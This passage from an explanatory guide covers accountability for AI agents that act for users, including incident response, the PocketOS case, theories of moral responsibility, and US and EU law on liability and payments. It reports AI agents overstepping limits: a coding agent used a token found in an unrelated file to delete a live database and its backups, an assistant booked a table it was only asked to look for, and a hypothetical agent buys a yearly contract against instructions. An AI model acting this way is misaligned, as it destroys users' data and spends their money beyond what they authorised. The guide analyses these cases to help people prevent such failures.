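| Which video program to keep | The one that sales uses | The cheaper one | The cheaper one opens all the old recordings |
| Whether to pay yearly for a discount | No | Yes | The team has used the program every month for two years |
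| Whether the $2,000 covers programs bought for one client | Yes | No | The contract lets the company bill the client for them |

The last column matters most because a manager who cannot name anything that would change their mind either has not thought about the choice or has a fixed rule. If it is a fixed rule, the agent should receive it as an instruction.

Few people could fill in this table from memory. The manager can ask the agent to list the choices and make the best case for each option, but to withhold its recommendation until the manager has answered. The paper on the trial makes similar proposals, and Turner suggests putting such a request in the agent's file of standing instructions. The agent could still leave a choice off its list, so the manager should also ask a colleague who has done the job by hand.

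Some indirect evidence supports answering first. Analysts who had taken a side kept it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, whereas analysts overall went against the agent's lean in only 14% of decisions. But those who took a side may have had stronger opinions to begin with, and most of them still gave way. A manager who has written down an answer may still give way too, but they will see that they did and can then ask whether the agent offered a new fact or just a confident argument.

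When the agent can do the work both ways, comparing the results is more reliable than introspection. The trial's four analytical decisions had two options each, so an agent could probably run all 16 possible analyses in minutes. If all 16 estimates are above the board's threshold, the analyst can leave those choices to the agent. If half are below it, the board needs to know that the result depends on those choices. Similarly, the manager could ask for two lists of unused programs, one with a 30-day cutoff and one with a 90-day cutoff, and look only at the programs that appear on just one of them.

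If the manager cannot answer for a particular choice, they can give that choice to someone who can, such as the head of design, and still delegate the rest to the agent. Filling in the table might take ten minutes, which would reduce the time saved on the downgrades from about 47 minutes to 37. The table would not be worth filling in for a single $15 plan that the manager can restore with a click.

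Researchers could test whether writing down answers first helps by repeating the trial and asking a random half of the analysts to do so before the agent gives its view. If the agent's lean still moved those analysts' choices by about 72 points, writing the answers first would have achieved very little.

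## Tracing a failure to the people who can answer for it

People discover some failures long after the checks are over. Suppose the designer returns from parental leave and finds only three projects in the design program. The agent downgraded her plan two months ago, and the vendor has since deleted her other projects. The manager now has to recover what they can and explain to the designer, the client and their own boss how it happened.

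### The first steps

1. Stop the agent, including any scheduled runs, and do not ask it to repair the damage. As Abdelwahab (2026) warns in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse. He works for the cloud provider Railway and gives no figures, but the advice is cheap to follow.
2. Revoke its access. Closing the agent's window does not cancel its passwords or access tokens, and another program could still use them. It is safer to disable the agent's login than to delete it, because deletion may also erase the vendor's history of what the agent did.
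3. Preserve the records. The manager should export the trace and photograph the vendor's pages before anyone changes them. Some services keep activity logs for only a few weeks.
4. Restore as much as possible, after copying whatever is left, because an old backup can overwrite work that people have done since. The manager should ask the vendor's staff about backups even if the website shows none.
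5. Tell the people affected. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an outsider may need to know which action involved them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. The client may also have its own copies of the files, or a deadline the manager does not know about.

If the vendor is about to erase something, phoning the vendor comes before everything except stopping the agent.

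### The records needed to reconstruct it

| Record | Question it helps answer | In the subscription job |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, including standing rules and later messages | Did anyone ask for this? | "Downgrade unused programs", and any rule about people on leave |
| Permissions in force at the time | What could the agent do? | Its login for the design program, and its allow and deny rules |
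| Tool calls and their results, with times | What did it do, and what did the page show? | The click on "Confirm", and the warning above the button |
| Approvals, with the exact wording and the answer | What did the person know? | Whether the prompt mentioned deleted projects |
| Versions of the model, the agent program and its settings | Can someone reproduce the failure? | The model that ran that day, which may since have changed |

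These records are much more useful if the company can connect them. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient. They recommend giving each action one identifier that appears in every record about it. The manager could then follow a downgrade from the original request to the vendor's deletion notice.

Keeping a full trace of the agent's work also carries risks, because it may contain passwords, client emails and details of when colleagues log in. Shi and DiFranzo want different people to see different extracts, all linked to the same underlying record. The client, for example, needs to know what happened to its files but doesn't need to see the other 11 downgrades.

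### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database, which Railway stored. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the deletion to April 24.

The next day the founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in "staging", a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. To do this it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove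 web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one command, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups stored in the same volume.

Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

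Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery of the data on Sunday, and that he and Cooper both said it took 30 minutes once they were in touch. It is unclear when those 30 minutes began, because Crane's first post quotes a reply from Cooper but also complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. Railway had separate backups at another site. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's command had made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, so Crane had good reason to believe they were gone.

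The two companies still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, including tokens limited to one project or environment, but admits that Railway's website did not make the choice obvious. As he describes them, most of these limits restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. Even if Crane had chosen a narrower token for managing live web domains, it might therefore still have been able to delete the live database.

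### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and had taken a destructive action nobody requested without understanding what it was doing or reading Railway's documentation. Crane treats the reply as an admission, and many news reports repeated it.

A model produces such an answer as it does any other text, from the conversation so far and patterns it learned in training, so the answer may not describe the process that led to the command. By then the conversation contained the deletion, a set of safety rules and a question from the data's owner. An apology citing the rules was a likely reply, whatever had caused the deletion.

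An investigator can check parts of the confession. The agent said it had broken a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The command that deleted the volume was not a git command, so the agent may have broken the spirit of that rule but not its wording. It also cited a broader rule against guessing. To prevent a repeat, people can rewrite a rule that is too narrow, but they need a technical block to back up a rule the agent ignores.

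The published confession also doesn't mention that the token had excessive permissions or that there was no way to undo the command. Anyone who accepted it as the whole explanation would try to make the agent more careful, but wouldn't restrict the token's permissions or add a way to undo the command.

Developers could test the agent's claim that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. They could rebuild the situation with worthless data and run the agent 100 times, then another 100 times with the volume clearly labelled as live. If the agent deleted the volume 30 times without the label and twice with it, the claim would look plausible. Developers need the exact versions and settings to rebuild the situation, which is one reason to record them.

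### What each party knew and could have done

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | A cheap precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user and deployer | That it kept a token among its files, though Crane says he did not know its powers | Which files the agent could read, and whether another copy of the data existed | Store the token elsewhere, and keep a recent backup with a different provider |
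| Cursor, maker of the coding tool | That users had reported similar failures, according to Crane | The agent's built-in instructions and the approval settings it offered | Ask before any command that deletes data on an outside service |
| Anthropic, maker of the model | That agents sometimes go beyond what users want | The model's training, but not PocketOS's files or Railway's commands | None that is obvious for this case |
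| Railway, the cloud provider | That the command deleted data at once and for good | The token's powers, the command and the backups | Delay the deletion so that the customer can undo it |

The case against Railway is the strongest. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but the command the agent used had no such delay. Railway added one within days, which suggests that the precaution was fairly easy to add. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the company made the change after seeing the incident. Abdelwahab says the command originally had no delay because customers' automated scripts relied on commands taking effect immediately. Tom's Hardware interprets his post as accepting some of the blame.

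Railway probably also had a recent warning. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong volume with the same command on April 13 and losing live data. A Railway employee replied that the command bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. The forum gives only approximate dates, so the reply may have come after the PocketOS incident. The post does not mention an agent, and people could evidently make this mistake without one.

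PocketOS could have protected itself with a separate backup. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, though he says the warning was buried. He had much less chance of finding out what the token could do.

Cursor's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Crane says its advertised guardrails failed, and he notes that a Cursor employee acknowledged a fault in another safety feature in December 2025. But he does not say whether he had set Cursor to run commands without asking. If he had, PocketOS removed a check that Cursor offered. If Cursor was supposed to ask and didn't, the failure is largely Cursor's. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article includes no reply from either.

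Anthropic could have trained the model to be more cautious, though Crane leaves the model's part for later. Better training would make such actions rarer everywhere, but it takes considerable resources and may not work in a particular case.

All these precautions look easier in hindsight than they were, because a small company has hundreds of files and settings, and any of them might matter one day. The 48-hour delay is such strong evidence against Railway because it shows that Railway had already recognised the danger and built the remedy, but had not applied it to the command that programs use.

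### Whether anyone is responsible for what the agent chose

No one decided to delete the database. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which no one can justly be held responsible.

People are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. If a machine learns while it operates, a manual can't describe what it will do, because its behaviour depends on experience that the manufacturer never saw. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child. He thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer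 or the parents responsible if neither could have predicted this.

In his view, having a person check every decision would not close the gap, because many machines work too fast to be checked or draw on more information than their operators have. If a human expert could supervise every machine, nobody would need the machines.

The PocketOS case fits this argument in some ways. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would open that file on that Friday, and nine seconds was too short for anyone to intervene. The agent's behaviour also depended on files and error messages that the model's developer never saw, although the model, unlike Matthias's machines, did not have to learn while operating.

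It is hard to say how much a person must be able to predict to be responsible for a failure. A driver with worn brakes is responsible for the crash even without knowing when or where the brakes would fail. Similarly, a person who can't predict an agent's exact steps can still see that it might delete something important if it has a command line, a powerful token and no undo period. Matthias argues that this kind of knowledge doesn't help settle who is responsible, because a statistic about how well most elevators work is no guarantee against an error. That seems too strict, since we blame people for taking risks carelessly even though they rarely know how those risks will turn out. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without properly advertising its dangers.

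Several philosophers therefore reply that the people who put a system to use remain responsible. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. The example of a drunk driver in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control suggests how to trace responsibility to an earlier choice. At PocketOS, the earlier choices were to let an agent work near a live token and to rely on one company for both data and backups.

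This reply is convincing about the customer's fault, but blaming only the customer is unfair. Railway also chose to encourage people to connect agents to its platform, and Cursor chose to sell a tool that could run commands. Each can be at fault without reducing the fault of the others, even though they have to divide any repair bill.

It also matters what "responsible" means. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four, which are roughly gaps in culpability (who deserves blame), moral accountability (who can explain what happened), public accountability (whether the public can get an explanation) and active responsibility (who takes on the duty to prevent harm). In the PocketOS case, many parties could be blamed, but the clearest gap was in active responsibility, because apparently nobody had the job of finding out what the token could do.

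Even when somebody is responsible, the injured party may have no way to hold them to account. Shi and DiFranzo describe accountability as a procedure in which some forum can question a person, judge them and require a correction. Crane found such a forum on the social network X, where his post drew more than 6.8 million views, but a customer should not need a viral post to find out whether a backup exists. Antjanlaban's thread on the support forum ends with the employee's reply that the deletion was permanent, followed by an automatic notice marking the problem as solved. Railway had also replied to antjanlaban elsewhere, so the customer may have recovered the data.

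### When blame falls on the nearest person

The opposite danger is that somebody with little control takes all the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. The press initially blamed human error. Investigators later also found a badly designed control room and managers who had put up with a faulty filter for weeks. Elish accepts that the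 operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that people treated those actions as the whole explanation.

Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered none. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. These accidents became public only after months of inquiry, whereas Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a sudden and highly publicised failure. The office manager's boss would therefore be wise not to blame anyone in the first week.

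Crane did not become a moral crumple zone. He owned the company and told the story first, blaming Cursor and Railway. Cooper's statement to ABC News instead attributed the failure to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. Both accounts give a large role to the agent, which cannot compensate a rental firm or redesign a token. Headlines about a rogue agent can protect companies in much the same way as headlines about human error.

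An employee would have been in a weaker position. If a junior programmer at PocketOS had saved the token in that file, people might have blamed the incident on that one person's carelessness. The office manager could be blamed in the same way, especially if the log shows that they clicked "Allow".

### How much an approval should count

In Matthias's account, a manual makes the operator responsible because it describes what the machine will do. A permission prompt can do the same for one action, which suggests that approval passes responsibility to the user when the prompt describes what the agent will do.

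Suppose that Cursor had shown Crane the agent's command and he had allowed it. The command contained the word "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and numbers identifying the volume. Crane could have seen from this that the agent was about to delete some storage, but not that the storage held the live database. He would have been at fault for approving a deletion without asking what it would delete, but that would hardly amount to accepting the loss of his customers' bookings.

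Inattention to approval prompts makes it harder to decide who is accountable. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands. A developer that knows this and still relies on a prompt as its only safeguard has chosen a safeguard it expects to fail. The prompt may then do more to record consent than to prevent harm, and the person who clicked takes the blame for the system's failure.

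An approval should make the user answerable for what the prompt clearly told them. If approvals never counted, users would have no reason to read the prompts and no way to authorise a risky action they wanted. A developer could object that adults are responsible for what they choose not to read, but the user's carelessness does not excuse the developer's. The developer should remain answerable for user inattention that it could predict and easily guard against.

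| What the manager approved | Who should mainly answer for the lost projects |
|---|---|
| "Allow click on Confirm?" | Whoever designed the prompt, unless the manager already knew what the button did |
| A prompt stating that all but three projects will be permanently deleted, as one of 12 that day | The manager |
| The same prompt, as the 60th in an hour | The manager for clicking on without reading, and whoever set up a check that required 60 answers |

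In the last case, "whoever set up a check" might be the developer, the IT department or the manager, depending on who chose the settings. These are moral judgements, and the law may assign the financial loss to someone else. To judge fairly, the company needs to know exactly what the prompt said, how many prompts came before it, and how long the manager had to answer. A log that records only "approved by user" would make all three cases look the same.

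## Who bears the loss in law

Even if the manager and the company agree on who was at fault for the lost design projects, the client may want compensation, and the company may want somebody else to pay it. Different legal rules cover contracts, payments and harm, and they do not always place the loss on whoever was morally at fault. They also vary between countries and, in the United States, between states.

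An AI agent cannot pay damages itself. AI has no legal personhood under US law, so it cannot own property or owe a debt (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). A court must therefore award any damages against a user, a developer or some other person or company.

### When an agent's agreement binds its user

Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, recounts that investor Jason Yeh asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. The assistant booked a table instead, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. Whether he owed the restaurant anything depends on whether the booking legally counts as his.

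Every US state except New York has adopted some version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, points out that the Act already covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule that also covers New York, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

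Yeh therefore could not escape the booking just by showing that no human approved it. But the Act provides only that a contract *may* arise this way. It does not settle what happens when the program does something its user did not want. Its drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and thought that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They had in mind programs that follow preset rules, and left courts room to reconsider if AI programs began to act autonomously.

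The Act's rule on errors probably does not apply when the manager's own agent makes a mistake. The rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct the order. The shopper can cancel if they tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and have not benefited from them. Most checkout pages also fall outside the rule because they offer a chance to correct the order, even if the agent clicks past it.

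The ordinary law of mistake may still help the buyer if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that something was wrong. A vendor that receives an order for 2,000 licences from an office of 20 people should probably confirm the order before sending the bill.

### Why agency law fits imperfectly

Courts have long dealt with people who act for others. Suppose the manager tells a human assistant to spend no more than $100 a month, and the assistant signs a contract for $150. If the company's own conduct led the vendor to believe that the assistant could sign, the company is probably bound, because the assistant had "apparent authority". The company can then try to recover the money from the assistant, who disobeyed.

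The part of this reasoning that concerns the vendor applies fairly well to an AI agent. A company that gives an agent an administrator's login and a payment card gives the vendor good reason to accept the agent's orders. A private instruction such as "no annual contracts" does little to change that, because the vendor never saw it.

A company cannot recover its losses from an AI agent, because the agent has no legal duties to breach and no money to repay. Human agents owe loyalty to the people they represent. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of an estate agent, who must tell a homebuyer about any payment from someone else. If an AI agent favours vendors that pay its developer a commission, the user would need a claim against the developer.

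Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects courts to ask whether whoever deployed the agent authorised its conduct. That question is sensible but hard to answer when the only instruction was "get it under $2,000".

Many US laws require a business to show the customer certain terms, and the Consumer Bankers Association notes that these laws do not address whether showing them only to the customer's agent is enough. Consumers may therefore also be able to argue that it is not.

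### When a business uses the agent

The vendor may use an agent too. Suppose its support agent tells the manager that the company can recover deleted projects for 90 days, but the vendor erases them after 30.

The best-known ruling on such a promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

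The tribunal rejected this, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an agent that signed a contract or moved money.

Courts have mostly ruled similarly since. Schneier reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers. In the United States, a court let discrimination claims proceed against the software company Workday, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The ruling did not establish that Workday discriminated, but it suggests that a supplier and its business customer could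 both be liable for the same decision.

If the support agent makes a promise about deleted files, the manager should save a copy. The vendor will find it hard to disown the promise, but the company would still have to show that relying on it caused a loss.

### Who pays for an unwanted payment

A user's debt to a seller is separate from a bank's duty to refund a payment. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its Regulation E limit what consumers can lose through unauthorised transfers from their bank accounts, including debit card payments. The Consumer Bankers Association summarises the limits:

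| When the customer reports the transfer | Most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two days of discovering it | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it | $500 |
| After 60 days | No fixed limit |

The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer. But the limits on the customer's liability generally do not apply if the customer gave someone a card or password and that person spent more than the customer allowed. For example, if someone lends a friend a debit card to buy a $20 lunch and the friend takes out $300, the bank does not have to refund the $300. The customer can prevent further losses by telling the bank that the friend no longer has permission.

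It is uncertain whether Regulation E treats an AI agent like a friend who was given the customer's card or password. The rule refers to a "person" who received them, and software is not a person. This does not clearly help the customer, because an unauthorised transfer must also come from a person other than the customer. If the agent is only a tool, the customer arguably made the payment. If the "person" is the agent's developer, the customer gave the developer access.

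The customer's case is stronger when a criminal takes over the agent, because the customer never gave the criminal access. The Consumer Bankers Association says the exception does not apply when somebody gets the card or password through fraud or robbery.

Lawyers for the banks are also uneasy. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI agents could greatly increase what banks owe under Regulation E, whereas the trade group thinks customers may bear these losses. Both can cite the same regulation because it was not written for a payer that is neither the customer nor another person.

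A separate rule for credit cards, Regulation Z, limits the customer's loss to $50 unless the spender had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. Someone who gives an agent their card number has probably given it such authority. The major card networks go further than the law and promise that customers will pay nothing for unauthorised purchases, but this again depends on what "unauthorised" means. Agents might also use newer payment methods, such as digital currencies, that come with no such promise.

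The office manager has less protection than a consumer. Regulation E covers only accounts for personal, family or household use. The $50 credit card limit does extend to business cards, but a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to give it up. The protection therefore depends largely on the company's contracts with its bank.

Checking statements promptly matters under either set of rules. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents, in which the median time to discovery was 70 days. Most were not payment errors, which are easier to notice because they appear on a statement. Still, a customer who took 70 days to find an unwanted transfer could have missed the 60-day deadline, depending on when the bank sent the statement.

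### What the banks changed in late 2026

In October, several large US banks limited outside agents' access to customers' accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi bars third-party agents from logging in or making transactions, though some approved services can read account information. Bank of America said it would keep its limits while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments an AI agent authorises.

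In November, banks turned to liability:

| Bank | Change in November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | May treat a request through a third-party AI tool as the customer's own, and may block some tools | The bank's own summary |
| Citi | Customers are responsible for what third-party agents do on their behalf | Press reports |
| PNC and Citizens | Similar terms or warnings | Press reports |

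Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says its new online access terms took effect on November 24. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) describes Citi's change. Inteligencia's *AI Agent Liability* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Citi's terms make the customer responsible even if criminals hack the agent, and that PNC and Citizens took a similar position. Citi's own AI agents do not expose customers to this added liability, so the consequences of a mistaken transfer at Citi could depend on whose software made it.

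These terms partly follow earlier ones. An older version of Citi's *TERMS & CONDITIONS* already treated any access with a valid password as authorised, and held business customers responsible when employees or third parties used their passwords without authorisation. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treated all actions by a customer's human delegate as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend".

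The same Wells Fargo agreement makes customers solely responsible for such transactions "unless prohibited by applicable law". Consumers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a bank cannot turn a theft into an authorised transfer by changing its terms. The terms may still help a bank argue that the customer gave the agent access, a point on which the law is unclear. A business has no such protection under the Act, so the terms could determine the outcome of its case.

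Who bears the loss is still unsettled. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on AI agents were unfair to customers.

### Signed payment authorisations

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) observes that in these disputes a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. If the manager says, "I told it monthly billing only," the card issuer has no easy way to check.

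Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 partly to fill this gap. The protocol is a shared set of technical rules for payments by agents, and its central idea is a signed record called a mandate. In outline, a purchase works like this:

1. The user says what the agent may buy, and software turns this into a record with definite limits, such as "video software, billed monthly, up to $150 a month".
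2. The user signs the record with a secret digital key, typically on their own device. Others can then verify that the signature came from that key and that nobody has altered the record since.
3. If the user is present for the purchase, they also sign the final basket, with its exact contents and price. If they are away, the agent has to stay within the limits they signed earlier.
4. A further record tells the bank or card network that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

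If the agent buys a one-year contract when the signed record permits only monthly billing, the company has strong evidence that the agent exceeded its authority. A vendor that received the record before the sale also had reason to know this. But if the record says only "up to $150 a month", a one-year contract at that price is within the limit, and the signature is evidence that the company authorized the purchase.

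Signed records therefore have the same weakness as permission prompts. They prove that someone agreed to certain words, but not that the person read them or that the software translated the request correctly. A thief with the user's unlocked phone might also be able to sign. Even if a record proves that the agent exceeded its limits, it does not determine whether the seller, the bank or the developer must pay.

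The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that the industry could settle such questions through private rules that bind developers as well as banks and merchants, as the card networks did for cards. That seems promising for payments, but it would not help with a free downgrade that deletes a client's files, because no payment takes place.

### Harm to other people

The client whose files disappeared never agreed to the agent's terms of use. If the company promised in a contract to keep the files, the client can usually claim for breach of contract, and it makes little difference how careful the company was.

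Without such a promise, the client would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the loss. Much would depend on the company's choices before the work began. Giving the agent a full administrator's login when a view-only one was available would hurt the company's defense, while a recent backup would help it, even if the backup turned out to be incomplete. Many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the client could recover nothing.

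The client could also sue the developer, arguing that the agent's design was defective, its safeguards were inadequate, or the developer failed to warn users of its limits. Competition Policy International says Florida's attorney general has made this kind of argument in a lawsuit against OpenAI. It also cites Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that conduct which seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards firm up. For example, a court might excuse a missing undo period in 2026 but not in 2030.

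A company and its supplier can agree between themselves who will pay. Their agreement does not bind the injured client, who can still sue either of them.

#### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the client sued in California, the company could not use that defense.

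The law bars only the defence that the agent acted alone, and does not make anyone automatically liable. The client would still have to prove its case. The company could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, that something else caused the loss, or that the vendor or the client was partly to blame. The foreseeability argument may in practice restore part of the barred defence, because the company could still say it had no reason to expect what the agent did.

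#### The FTC chairman's remarks

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar view at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. Hennis (2026) reports in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that Ferguson compared agents to tools and resisted describing them as actors that "break loose". Ferguson said that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the records showed the systems had followed someone's instructions.

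These conference remarks do not create a rule or determine who must compensate whom. They also fit some failures better than others. If a manager asks for unused accounts to disappear and the agent deletes them, the instruction explains the result. But nobody asked the agent at PocketOS to delete a database, so in that case it is more useful to ask who gave the agent access and who could have limited the damage.

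Vogel mentions a proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy to extend the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

#### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain.

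The directive covers less than its name suggests, because only individuals can claim and only for certain kinds of harm:

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Can the injured party claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A person suffers a physical injury | Yes |
| A person loses family photographs | Yes, for a material loss such as the cost of recovering them |
| A company loses its client's design files | No, because companies cannot claim |
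| A freelancer loses files used for work | No, because the directive excludes data used professionally |
| A person pays for a subscription they did not want | No, because the loss is purely financial |

In a similar example from Hennis, an agent wrongly merges two customer records and destroys a sales team's history of one customer. Most of the losses in the subscription job are of this kind, so the company and its client would have to rely on contracts and national law.

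According to Hennis, a business also becomes the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Writing standing instructions probably would not count, but rebuilding the agent and offering it to clients might.

### Whether a user can let an agent into someone else's website

The manager's agent also has to log in to vendors' websites, and a vendor may object. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it unlawful to access a computer without authorisation. It is hard to say whose authorisation counts when the account belongs to a customer but the website belongs to the vendor.

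Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged in to Amazon accounts at the users' request. In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The court found that the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had not authorised the agent. By June the case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Competition Policy International.

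In a similar dispute in 2016, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power Ventures, a company that used people's Facebook accounts with their permission but continued after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. That decision favours Amazon, although the court could still treat an agent that works for one shopper at a time differently.

If the March ruling stands, websites will have broad power to block agents that their customers want to use. Websites have legitimate reasons to block agents, such as security, and may also want people to keep seeing their advertisements. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that this power could restrict consumer choice.

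Amazon sued the developer, not the shoppers. The office manager is less likely to be sued than to have a vendor block the agent halfway through a job or suspend the company's account for breaking the vendor's terms of use. The manager should check those terms before giving an agent the login to any program that holds client files.

### One mistaken purchase

Suppose the manager now gives the agent a company credit card with a $200 monthly limit and writes, "Move the video program to a cheaper plan, billed monthly." The program costs $180 a month. On the vendor's checkout page, a one-year contract at $150 a month is already selected, and the agent confirms it. The purchase goes through because the monthly charge is within the card limit, and the company has committed itself to paying $1,800 over the year.

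If the company uses the program all year, it saves $360 and has little to complain about. Suppose instead that it stops needing the program after three months. It then owes $1,350 for nine months of software nobody uses. Under US law, its options look roughly like this:

| Who the company asks to bear the loss | Likely answer | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | No. It displayed the terms and could not see the manager's instruction | The vendor hid the one-year term, or had a signed record limiting the agent to monthly billing |
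| The card issuer | No. The company gave the agent the card | A criminal had taken over the agent |
| The developer | Probably no. Its terms are likely to limit what it owes for financial losses | The developer had promised that the agent would never buy anything without asking |
| The manager | Rarely. Employers normally bear the cost of employees' honest mistakes | The manager knowingly broke a company rule |

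The company would therefore probably pay the $1,350, even though the agent disobeyed the manager's clear instruction. Blocking the card would stop the charges but not cancel the debt. The manager's best chance is to contact the vendor on the day of the purchase, before the company has used the new plan, and ask it to switch the contract to monthly billing. Many vendors would agree to keep a customer.

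A person in the EU who bought the same plan for private use would have more protection. They could usually cancel an online contract within 14 days without giving a reason, though they might have to pay for the days they had used. The Product Liability Directive would not help either buyer.

### Who should bear the loss

Much of this law is unsettled, so courts and legislators still have to decide who bears the loss. Legal economists often recommend placing it on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. With AI agents, that is the user, the deployer or the developer, depending on the case.

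Users know what they want and decide how much access to give. If they bear the loss, they have reason to set a low card limit and read the final prompt, and careful users do not have to subsidise careless ones through higher prices. But users can't easily judge how reliable an agent is. Suppose one agent makes an unwanted purchase once in 1,000 orders and another once in 2,000. Someone who places 100 orders a year has about a 90% chance of seeing no mistake that year from the first and 95% from the second. They could use either for years without learning which is more reliable.

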